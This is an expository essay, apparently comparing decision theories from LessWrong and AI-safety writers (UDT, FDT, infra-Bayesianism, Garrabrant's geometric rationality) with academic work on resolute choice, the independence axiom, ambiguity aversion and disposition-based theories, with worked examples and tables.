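Years after proposing UDT, Dai wrote on LessWrong that it was curious that none of Dai's ideas had a following in academia or had been rediscovered there, and asked how big academia's blind spots were. Sylvester Kollin, who posts as SMK, answered that UDT was not a rigorous proposal and had no published paper, and doubted that it was clearly different from McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive decision theory. Sami Petersen wondered why supporters of such a popular idea did not know of academic analogues from the early 1990s, and suggested that academics might ask in turn how big LessWrong's blind spots were.

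Dai thought this unfair. The parts of UDT had academic analogues, but as far as Dai knew, nobody in academia had combined them into one theory. Dai cared about the combination of updatelessness with the idea that an agent chooses the output of an algorithm, which may run in several places at once. A paper by Nate Soares of MIRI and the philosopher Ben Levinstein later presented a theory of that kind and cited Meacham. Dai had probably come across Meacham's paper and forgotten it, and noted that it came out after the first UDT posts.

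Kollin described the causal version of Meacham's theory as basically "updateless CDT" and the evidential version as "updateless EDT", and Dai accepted that they seemed equivalent. Kollin did not equate resolute choice with UDT, because resolute choice is much more permissive. It requires an agent to keep to a plan, but not to maximize expected utility relative to a prior.

Petersen's date is therefore too early for the most distinctive part of UDT. McClennen had certainly defended acting on a plan against later preferences, and anyone who presents that idea as new has overlooked his work. But McClennen's agent has to adopt a plan. The first close academic match for a rule without that requirement is in a paper by Meacham that was still a draft three months before Dai's post. Dai and Meacham seem to have discovered the same idea independently. Dai extended it by treating the agent as an algorithm,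 although that part of functional decision theory also resembles academic work.

Kollin also asked what was special about Dai's combination, since decision theories can vary in many other ways. Dai answered that UDT had excited LessWrong's writers because it seemed to solve many problems at once, but that they had since found more and more problems with no clear fix. Dai had already written of being "really not sure" that UDT was on the right track.

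Vocabulary caused some of the disagreement. The wiki page on UDT calls causal and evidential decision theory dynamically inconsistent because agents who follow them refuse to pay Omega but would have agreed in advance to pay. Kollin objected to a similar statement elsewhere on the forum, because a sophisticated chooser refuses to pay and is still dynamically consistent in the academic sense. It predicts its refusal, so it never adopts a plan that it will abandon. The forum writer had meant that a stable agent never needs to commit itself, but Kollin thought this definition begged the question against sophisticated choice. Another participant proposed the term "self-endorsement" for a theory that an agent would keep if it could choose any theory. Kollin pointed out that philosophers already discussed nearly the same property as "self-recommendation". Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982,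 and Meacham's paper has a section on it.

### Is it rational to keep to a plan?

Kollin had the impression that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or even incoherent, at least as a rule based on preference. Gustafsson argues this in detail, because resolute choice would otherwise defeat money-pump arguments. In the version where the dean first asks for a small fee to go away, a resolute candidate could plan to refuse every offer, keep her contract and pay nothing. Gustafsson finds six accounts of how she might do this and rejects them all.

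| Version | What happens once she adopts the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She follows it even when she prefers not to. | If her preferences cover everything she cares about, acting against them is irrational. |
| Revision | Her preferences change to favour the plan. | If she has to change her preferences to escape, the original ones still seem irrational. |
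| Constraint | She becomes unable to depart from it. | People can depart from their plans. Binding oneself is an extra option, like Ulysses's ropes. |
| Second-order | She has a higher-order preference for being steadfast. | This belongs among her overall preferences, which the axioms already cover. |
| Fine-grained | She counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it now. |
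| Conservative | She follows it unless she prefers to depart. | She still falls for the dean's scheme, and where she has no preference for the plan, departing from it is not irrational. |

The last version matters for the dispute over incomplete preferences. An agent that has given up A for B can avoid a loss by refusing to swap B for A⁻, a worse version of A. Thornley and Petersen defend rules of this kind. Gustafsson's argument implies that once A is no longer available, A⁻ being worse than A gives the agent no reason to refuse the swap.

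Defenders of resolute choice can reply to the first objection that the plan serves the agent's goals, because carrying it out still leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted a plan. Gustafsson, who attributes this reply to the philosopher David Gauthier, answers that this is the wrong comparison once the agent is carrying out the plan, because the agent can then depart from it and get something it prefers to both of those outcomes.

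Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, holds that decisions appear to have rational authority over later conduct. A person who acts on a past decision is in rational control of what she does, since the decision does not physically force her to act. This view avoids the objection to the constraint version, but it contradicts Gustafsson's claim that a past decision gives no reason by itself. Bermúdez (2010) attributes the difficulty to a clash of perspectives. Resolute choice looks compelling when we assess the whole sequence, but the agent has to act from a point inside it.

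Both sides can accept that description, so the dispute is about separability, the principle that only the options still ahead should matter. Gustafsson assumes this principle. Resolute theorists reply that the agent first judged a whole gamble and is now judging one piece of it, so the two judgments need not agree. Meacham's charge of begging the question applies here too. Gustafsson's appeal to sunk costs is persuasive in the case of the candidate's contracts, but a resolute theorist would deny that it settles the general principle.

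Gustafsson's objections do not apply to UDT in the same way, because a UDT agent never adopts a plan and so doesn't have to revise its preferences or bind itself. It also doesn't act against its preferences when it hands over $100 after seeing tails. Dai gave the agent a utility function over how all the programs run, including the one in which the coin lands heads, so it still cares about what happens there and prefers to pay.

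This makes UDT consistent, but the question becomes what the agent should care about. In the exchange with Kollin, Dai acknowledged that UDT assumes away "indexical values", which most people seem to have. Someone with indexical values cares especially about what happens to her in her actual situation. Dai said the assumption was implicit and not totally intentional, and that it was unclear how to remove it without losing the benefits of updatelessness. Dai considered counterfactual mugging an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer for people, but was more certain that people should build AIs that pay.

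Kollin replied by separating three questions that could have different answers: whether updatelessness is rational, whether people should build updateless AIs, and whether advanced AIs would make themselves updateless. Gustafsson's arguments bear on the first question, but a designer who expects an AI to meet good predictors could want it to be updateless without deciding whether updatelessness is rational.

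A LessWrong commenter has suggested a stronger case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that never pays gets nothing. The example is a problem for a causal agent that updates, which refuses because paying now cannot change what it would have done in the other case. It gives less support to updatelessness itself, because an evidential agent that updates might also pay if it takes its choice as evidence of what it would have done in the other case.

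### A general commitment

To avoid the argument about rationality, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that LessWrong's writers had never been doing decision theory in the academic sense, and renamed their subject "commitment theory". In one example, Omega threatens to reveal something embarrassing unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it does so only if it predicts that you will pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing, if you can. The post suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and treating UDT and its relatives as attempts to specify what that commitment covers.

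On this account, it can be rational to make the commitment and irrational to carry it out. Its author accepts this and describes commitment theory as the study of how to force our future selves to be irrational. Academic writers had already distinguished training oneself to take one box in Newcomb's problem from taking one box when faced with the choice. The author credits Meacham with the closest academic theory and calls footnote 34 prescient, but thinks Meacham was wrong to present the idea as a theory of rational choice. The author does not fully endorse the new framing, and expects that anyone who tries to justify such choices will eventually have to face metaphysical questions.

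The proposal turns a hypothetical plan into a real one, which brings it closer to McClennen's view than to Dai's. It also raises the question of why an agent would make such a broad commitment. Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its guess before the agent is born. UDT would take one box, but a causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both, because nothing she commits to now can affect the guess. For the same reason, she has no motive to extend a general commitment to predictions that are already fixed. According to the post, the difference between her commitment and UDT hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to show.

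## Giving up the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom, each possible outcome contributes to a gamble's value in a way that doesn't depend on the other possible outcomes. Economists have argued over the axiom since Allais attacked it in 1953. Some AI safety writers now reject it too, largely because of updateless decision theory, in which an agent still cares about possibilities it has ruled out.

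### A coin toss between two children

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond published a short objection based on fairness. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) presents it as a story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either.

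Let A be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat and B the one in which Benjamin does. The mother is indifferent, so A ~ B. Independence says that mixing the same option into both sides leaves her indifferent. If we mix in A, at even odds, we get

{½A, ½A} ~ {½B, ½A}.

The left side is just A, and the right side is the coin toss, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Abigail the treat outright.

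Diamond was criticizing the economist John Harsanyi, whose version of utilitarianism implies that all three options are equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the mother on the grounds that every option ends with one child holding the treat, but only the toss gives each child a chance of one half. She can reasonably prefer the toss if a one-half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. Suppose a chance p of getting the treat is worth √p to a child. The toss is then worth about 0.71 to each child, or 1.41 in all, while giving the treat directly to one child is worth 1 to that child and nothing to the other.

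Defenders of independence often reply, as Benja Fallenstein did on LessWrong in 2012, that the mother's options have different outcomes. Getting a treat after a fair toss is not the same as getting it because your mother picked you, and if the mother values the two differently, her preference breaks no axiom. Fallenstein also compared independence to conservation of expected evidence: if one experimental result would make an action more attractive and the other would make it no less so, you should find it more attractive already.

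Ihor's 2026 LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* answered that no pattern of choices can violate the axiom if we may move any feature of a gamble into its outcomes. The axiom then gives no grounds for calling a choice irrational. If outcomes are just treats or sums of money, the axiom does rule out some preferences, including the mother's, but hers looks reasonable.

### Hammond's theorem and Machina's reply

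In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) defends independence without relying on intuitions about fairness. Hammond requires an agent's choices to depend on the consequences a decision tree makes available and not on how the tree is arranged, and requires the agent to choose in part of a tree as it would if that part stood alone. Hammond proves that such an agent's ranking of its options satisfies independence, and that if its choices are also continuous, it maximizes expected utility.

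Allais's gambles show why. Each column gives a gamble's payoff if an event with that probability occurs:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same in the last column, as do Gambles 3 and 4. Independence therefore requires people to ignore that column and choose either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

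Suppose a woman with these preferences faces a decision tree. With probability 89% she gets nothing. Otherwise she may choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain million amounts to Gamble 3, and planning to take the risk amounts to Gamble 4. She prefers Gamble 4, so she plans to take the risk. But if she also prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, she will abandon her plan when she reaches the choice. Hammond's conditions forbid this, because planning to take an option and taking it when the choice arrives lead to the same consequences.

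In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) turns this tree into a money pump. Before the chance event, someone offers to commit her to the risky option for a small fee. She predicts that she will otherwise take the certain million, leaving her with Gamble 3, so she pays. She ends up with Gamble 4 minus the fee, although she could have had Gamble 4 for free by choosing the risky option when she reached that choice.

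Machina illustrates his reply with the story of the treat. The coin lands in Abigail's favour, and Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She now faces the same choice, he argues, so by her own preferences she should toss again. Machina thinks a sensible mother would tell him that he has had his chance. She has already borne the risk that he would win, and that risk still matters to her choice even though he lost. An agent should therefore judge its remaining options as parts of the original gamble, including the branches that did not occur. Its preferences at each step then agree with its preferences at the start, so it can keep to a plan without acting against what it currently prefers.

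Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if the mother tossed again whenever Abigail won, Benjamin's overall chance would be ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, so the procedure would no longer be fair. They also consider a harder case, in which a decision maker can either give a whole good to Robbie or toss a coin between two other people, which slightly reduces what the winner gets. She prefers the toss. Once the coin has landed, though, giving the whole good to Robbie seems more efficient than giving a reduced one to the winner. They answer that switching to Robbie would take back the chances she had given the other two, which were worth something in themselves.

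This answer is strong in cases about fairness, because the chances belong to people who have an interest in them. It is less clear what an Allais chooser would lose by changing her mind. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) suggests that she may value some gambles in their own right, not only for what they lead to. If so, ending up with less money doesn't show that she has done badly by her own standards.

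### A couple choosing between cities

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI rejected independence in a 2022 forum post, "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational". Garrabrant's agent has several utility functions, each with a weight and each taking values between 0 and 1. It works out the expected utility of a lottery under every function and then takes their geometric mean. With two equally weighted functions, the value of a lottery L is

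V(L) = √(E[U₁] × E[U₂]).

This formula favours the mother's coin toss. If each child's utility is 1 with the treat and 0 without it, giving it to one child outright is worth √(1 × 0) = 0, and the toss is worth √(½ × ½) = ½.

In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple is deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so between those two they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. If he gets it, they will go. They decide that if he doesn't get it, they will move to Atlanta, since Bob has already done well in most of the possible futures. The following utilities fit the story:

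| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Without California, Atlanta scores √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35 and Boston scores √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.40. With an 80% chance of California, a plan to fall back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.44 and Bob 0.84, for a score of about 0.61. A plan to fall back on Boston gives them 0.40 and 0.88, for about 0.59. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference, which violates independence.

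Someone might try to exploit them by waiting until the job falls through and then offering, for a penny, to switch Atlanta for Boston. They would have paid if California had never been possible, but they refuse because they still count the futures in which Bob got the job. Garrabrant calls them updateless. He also imagines a version in which they hadn't compared Atlanta with Boston before the job fell through. They can still ask what they would have decided in advance, and do that.

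Most of this has a close match in the academic literature. The refusal to pay the penny is Machina's reply to Benjamin. The reversal appears in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) as a condition called "ex ante fairness for you". In their example, I prefer $8 for me and $5 for you to $7 each. But if a coin toss would give me $1,000 and you nothing on heads, I prefer that tails give us $7 each rather than $8 for me and $5 for you. Fudenberg and Levine show that several leading economic models of fairness fail to capture such preferences when expected utility is used to extend the models to gambles.

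Garrabrant's formula also belongs to a known family of rules, which apply an increasing function to each person's expected utility and add up the results. Simon Grant and colleagues published a rule of this kind in 2010, and Fudenberg and Levine describe it. Garrabrant's formula takes this form when you take its logarithm, which is a weighted sum of the logarithms of expected utilities.

Garrabrant adds the connection to updatelessness, which extends Machina's reply from risks people knew they were bearing to risks they had never thought about. Garrabrant also suggests that a single person could treat her own competing preferences the way the couple treats Alice's and Bob's. This resembles Wentworth's committee from three years earlier, except that Garrabrant's formula ranks every pair of options.

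Later in 2022 Garrabrant went further and called expected utility maximization "a mistake". As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for it assumes that after an observation you stop caring about worlds where the observation came out differently. The link between updatelessness and independence is older. In a comment on Ihor's post, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, recalled that the theory came partly from a 2009 post on independence and uncertainty about one's own location, written two months before the UDT post. The UDT post kept expected utility for mathematical uncertainty, but only as "a temporary placeholder".

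Another commenter denied that UDT violates independence. A UDT agent ranks policies by expected utility, so its preferences among policies satisfy the axiom, even if its individual acts look odd to someone who has updated. That seems right. Updatelessness removes one argument for independence, because the agent no longer has to judge a branch on its own, but it gives the agent no reason to violate the axiom. The couple's reason for violating it is fairness.

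### Growth over time

*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that geometry works without it. Ihor argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting all of Hammond's conditions, as a resolute chooser does. He credits this point to McClennen, so this part of the post is not a reinvention.

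Ihor connects resolute choice with ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, and presents this connection as new. For example, a bet on a fair coin might increase your wealth by 50% on heads and reduce it by 40% on tails. Your expected wealth grows by 5% per round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But over many rounds you will see about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Your wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% per round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

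You can do better by staking only part of your wealth. If you stake a fraction f each round, growth is fastest when

½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f)

is as large as possible, which happens at f = ¼. One head and one tail then multiply your wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125. For gamblers who start with $1,000 and play 100 rounds, the two strategies compare as follows:

| | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
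|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | $131,501 | $5.15 |
| Stake a quarter | $3,463 | $1,861 |

A few very lucky gamblers account for the high average in the top row. Ergodicity economists conclude that one person living through one sequence of bets should maximize growth over time and ignore the average across imaginary gamblers. This means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth when each bet multiplies wealth, and expected wealth when each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum.

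In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs derived the rule for multiplying bets and gave the same reason for it, that the logarithm comes from the arithmetic of repeated bets and not from how the gambler values money. The economist Paul Samuelson replied in 1971 that a strategy almost certain to leave you richer in the long run need not have the highest expected utility. For example, someone who valued every dollar equally would prefer the top row of the table.

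Commenters on Ihor's post made similar points without mentioning this exchange. One said that taking the bet makes sense if you have a dollar, need two, and have no other way to get them, even though the bet shrinks wealth over time. Another said that someone with a trillion dollars would have little reason to keep maximizing its growth.

The main dispute in the comments was whether an agent who maximizes growth violates independence. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also stakes a quarter of its wealth in each round, and it satisfies independence by definition. Ihor answered that the two agents choose differently when bets add or subtract fixed sums. Suppose someone with $100 can toss a coin to win $60 or lose $50. An agent following ergodicity economics accepts, because the average gain is $5. The logarithmic agent refuses, because winning would multiply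 its wealth by 1.6 and losing by 0.5, and the product, 0.8, is less than 1. A commenter replied that the logarithmic agent chooses more wisely, since repeated bets of that size could ruin a person.

Ihor also described how an agent would violate independence. If two gambles share a component that multiplies wealth, the agent evaluates them by the logarithm of wealth, and if the shared component adds fixed sums, it evaluates them by wealth itself. Changing the shared component can therefore reverse its preference. But this agent cares about the process that produces its money as well as the money, so we could restore independence by including the process in the outcome, a move Ihor had called empty.

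The link with resolute choice is even weaker. As one commenter pointed out, an agent that obeys independence also sticks to its plans, so to show that growth maximizers are resolute, Ihor needed a case in which one keeps to a plan that it would reject if it chose again partway through. The coin bet isn't such a case, because after any run of heads and tails, staking a quarter still maximizes growth from that point on.

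Thornley also objected to Ihor's original claim that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Gustafsson's tree shows that this claim is false, and Ihor added a correction. Ihor had also cited several economic theories that weaken independence as evidence that the axiom is too strong. Thornley replied that some of them, such as Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, describe how people choose, not how they should choose. Lara Buchak's theory is an exception because she defends it as a standard of rationality.

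### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg described a different violation of independence in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered $100 for a correct bet on one draw, many people choose red over black, but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same on both sides of each comparison, so someone who follows independence would favour red both times or black both times. These people seem to want a bet with known odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

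Ihor tried to explain this by growth too, arguing that growth is concave in the probability p of winning, so uncertainty about p lowers it on average. But the formula in the post, p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), is linear in p for any fixed stake f. A gambler who is equally likely to face p = ¼ or p = ¾ therefore has the same expected growth as one who faces p = ½. Ihor also argued that a gambler who knows the odds can adjust her stake to them. That gives her a reason to want information about the urn, but not to prefer an urn known to be evenly mixed.

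In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a rule that does fit Ellsberg's pattern. The agent has a set C of possible probability distributions and values an act f by its worst expected utility across the set:

V(f) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)].

If a dollar is one unit of utility, a bet on red is worth $33.33 under the worst-case rule, because the chance of red is always one third. A bet on black is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only $33.33. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept a weaker form of independence that applies only when the option mixed into both sides pays a constant amount. Unlike Bewley's unanimity rule, the worst-case rule ranks every pair of options.

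Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on the Alignment Forum in 2020, uses the same worst-case rule. They were addressing the problem that an ordinary Bayesian agent needs at least one hypothesis that describes its whole environment, and the real world is too complicated for that. In their theory, a hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions that makes predictions about some things and leaves the rest open. The agent does as well as it can against the worst distribution in the set.

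The theory also needs a rule for how the agent learns. Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays $100 on yellow, and plans to bet on black if she hears that the ball is not yellow. Together, the ticket and the planned bet are equivalent to the "black or yellow" bet, worth $66.67. If she hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution separately, the chance of red ranges from ⅓ to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to ⅔. Red now has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan.

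An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording, for every distribution, what it expected to receive in the branch it has ruled out. If the chance of black was b before the announcement, the chance of yellow was ⅔ − b. Betting on black is therefore worth 100b + 100(⅔ − b), or $66.67 whatever b is. Betting on red is worth $33.33 + 100(⅔ − b), which is only $33.33 in the worst case, when b is ⅔, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on black.

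Gilboa and Schmeidler published an update rule of this kind in 1993, in which the agent compares acts while holding fixed what it would have received if the event had not happened. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff later worked out other update rules that keep such agents to their plans. So neither the worst-case rule nor the main idea behind the update was new in 2020. Kosoy and Appel built on them a theory of learning for agents that act over long periods in environments they cannot fully describe. Kosoy's 2024 paper on repeated gambles uses the standard academic terms "credal set" (a set of distributions) and "lower prevision" (a worst-case expectation), which fits borrowing and extension better than rediscovery.

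### Paying to avoid information

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that agents like Ellsberg's can be exploited. For example, an agent that follows the worst-case rule might face a fair coin toss and a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. It values a $100 ticket on heads at $50 and a $100 ticket on red at nothing. It then learns only whether the results match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, heads is as likely as red, which could have any probability, and if they don't, heads is as likely as black, which is equally unknown. Either way, if the agent updates each distribution separately, it now values the heads ticket at nothing.

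The agent starts with the heads ticket and a $1 charge, which it values together at $49. It can pay another dollar to keep the ticket and learn nothing. Otherwise it will learn whether the coin and ball match, and may then swap the ticket and its charge for a free ticket on red. It predicts that it would swap, because it would then value both tickets at nothing and only the heads ticket carries a charge. But it now values the red ticket at nothing and the heads ticket at $48 even after a second charge, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept its original ticket without paying that dollar by turning down every offer.

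Elga and Gustafsson show that the same trap works on any agent with complete and transitive preferences that prefers betting on the coin to betting on the urn, and betting against the coin to betting against the urn. They do not assume that the agent follows the worst-case rule or expects to choose sensibly after an irrational move. They add that the result shows ambiguity aversion to be irrational only if being open to a money pump is a sign of irrationality.

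Their proof assumes that once an agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on the outcomes still possible. An agent that keeps an infra-Bayesian record of the ruled-out branch violates this assumption. It can turn down the first offer, keep its heads ticket whatever it learns, and pay nothing extra. The money pump is therefore a problem for worst-case agents that update in the ordinary way. For infra-Bayesian agents, the dispute is again about whether ruled-out branches should count.

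Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that possibilities already ruled out should count when someone bets on an urn, although they defend the mother who refuses to toss again. Her first toss gave both children something that a second toss would take away. The bettor has given nobody anything, and when she learns that the ball is not yellow, the odds she faces become more or less certain. Bradley and Stefánsson think she may reasonably change her mind, and that an agent that sticks to its original plan is refusing to take account of what it has learned.

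## Functional decision theory and its academic relatives

Functional decision theory (FDT) is AI safety writers' main attempt to replace causal and evidential decision theory. It tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the mind of anyone who predicts the agent. Philosophers had been reaching many of the same verdicts since the 1980s by evaluating an agent's dispositions instead of its acts. Of two papers on FDT submitted to philosophy journals, one was accepted and the other rejected. A referee of the rejected paper published his report.

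### Varying the output of a computation

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other doing so too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. An agent's act and an accurate prediction of it both depend, in this sense, on the function that the agent computes when it decides.

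An FDT agent compares its options by imagining that its decision function had a different output. In the imagined case, its copies' choices and its predictors' predictions change too, but things merely correlated with its decision do not. In the smoking lesion problem, a thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Under evidential decision theory in its standard form, an agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's decisions. The same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, although Gibbard and Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both.

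Functional decision theory (FDT) goes back to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky presented at length in 2010. To show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, he imagined offering a causal decision theorist the chance to bind herself before facing each one. She would gladly bind herself to take one box, because doing so before the prediction would probably put the million in it, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. An agent following timeless decision theory already chooses as though it were determining the output of its own computation. But it still updates on what it has seen, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. An FDT agent evaluates outputs from a standpoint before the observation, as in updateless decision theory (UDT).

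Causal graphs, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, make the contrast with causal decision theory exact. Arrows in the graph run from causes to effects. The operation do(X = a) sets the variable X to a by hand and changes only what lies downstream of X. Let V be the agent's utility, x what it has observed, P its probabilities and G its graph. Each theory picks the act a that makes one of these quantities largest:

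- Causal decision theory: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT's graph adds a node for the output of the decision function, with arrows to both the agent's act and the predictor's guess. The agent sets that node instead of the act. It also no longer conditions on the observation x. It uses x only to determine which node to set, namely the function's output for an agent that sees x.

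In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the opaque box has a 99% chance of holding the million if the node is set to "one box" and a 1% chance if it is set to "both boxes". FDT therefore takes one box. Its expected values are the same as those of evidential decision theory, but FDT calculates them by intervening on the node, which would not change the chance of having the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

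Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, separates FDT from both older theories. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival, but cannot enforce the payment. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, an agent gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential agents would refuse. The driver sees that their promises are false and usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent who has reached the city compares the two possible outputs for "I am in the city":

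- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

It therefore pays, even though it is already safe. With these stakes, paying is the better output whenever the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.03% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which they credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. The agent can see the million, and the predictor put it there only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid details of each story mislead people.

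Functional decision theory (FDT) has a large gap, which is that it takes its graph of logical dependence as given. What a function outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, so to consider a different output, an FDT agent has to imagine that a mathematical truth is false. Pearl explained how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence.

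### Older theories with the same verdicts

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asked why self-interested people should keep agreements when they could gain by breaking them. He answered with constrained maximization, a disposition to cooperate with people one expects to cooperate in return. He held that a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that acts expressing a rational disposition are also rational.

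Gauthier's argument requires people to be able to recognize one another's dispositions to some extent. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 to each person, mutual refusal 1/3, cheating a cooperator 1, and being cheated 0. If half the population are constrained maximizers, their disposition benefits them only when two of them recognize each other more than three times as often as a cheat fools one of them. An early LessWrong post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, identified the forum readers' view of Newcomb's problem as Gauthier's. It also separated the question of which disposition to want from that of which act is rational.

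Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* fixes problems in Gauthier's formulation. Fisher holds that intuitions about cases cannot settle whether disposition-based or causal decision theory is right, and prefers the former because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. The theory evaluates dispositions as of a "critical point" in time. In a forum discussion of timeless decision theory, one commenter objected that this point would come too late if the predictor had examined the universe before the agent was born. Another replied that the point could be placed earlier, since the world was already disposed to produce an agent with certain dispositions. FDT does not need this adjustment, because an accurate prediction depends on the same thing whenever it is made.

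Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), argues for taking one box in Newcomb's problem without leaving causal decision theory. In an ordinary causal model, the agent sets the act freely. Spohn adds a "reflexive" model, in which the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions appear as causes of the act. The predictor's guess can share those causes, so an agent who takes them into account can choose one box on causal grounds. Spohn applies similar reasoning to the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. He concludes that drinking it is rational.

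Roland Poellinger replied to Spohn in 2013 with another argument for taking one box. He kept Pearl's causal graphs but added links that represent non-causal knowledge, such as the knowledge that the prediction matches the choice. Four years later, FDT's graphs also combined causal arrows with non-causal dependence.

| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
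| Causal | Acts, by their effects | Both boxes | Refuses |
| Evidential | Acts, as evidence | One box | Refuses |
| Gauthier | Dispositions, by what the agent can expect from having them | One box | Pays |
| Fisher | Dispositions, as of the critical point | One box | Pays |
| Spohn | Acts together with the states of mind that cause them | One box | Pays, if it reasons as in the toxin puzzle |
| FDT | Outputs of the decision function | One box | Pays |

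In 2018 the philosopher Preston Greene gave the name "success-first" to the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, because they tie rationality to how well an agent does by following a theory. FDT belongs with them, since Yudkowsky and Soares defend it mainly by claiming that agents who follow it get more utility.

The main thing FDT adds to the disposition theories is the idea of a shared computation. Gauthier's cooperators do well because other people recognize their disposition to cooperate. Two copies of a program in sealed rooms cannot observe each other, and neither copy's disposition affects the other. Under FDT, their choices are a single output of the computation they share, and the decision is what that output should be. FDT is therefore easier to apply to software, which people can copy exactly, than to human character.

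### A referee's report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he separated his doubts about the theory from the faults of the paper.

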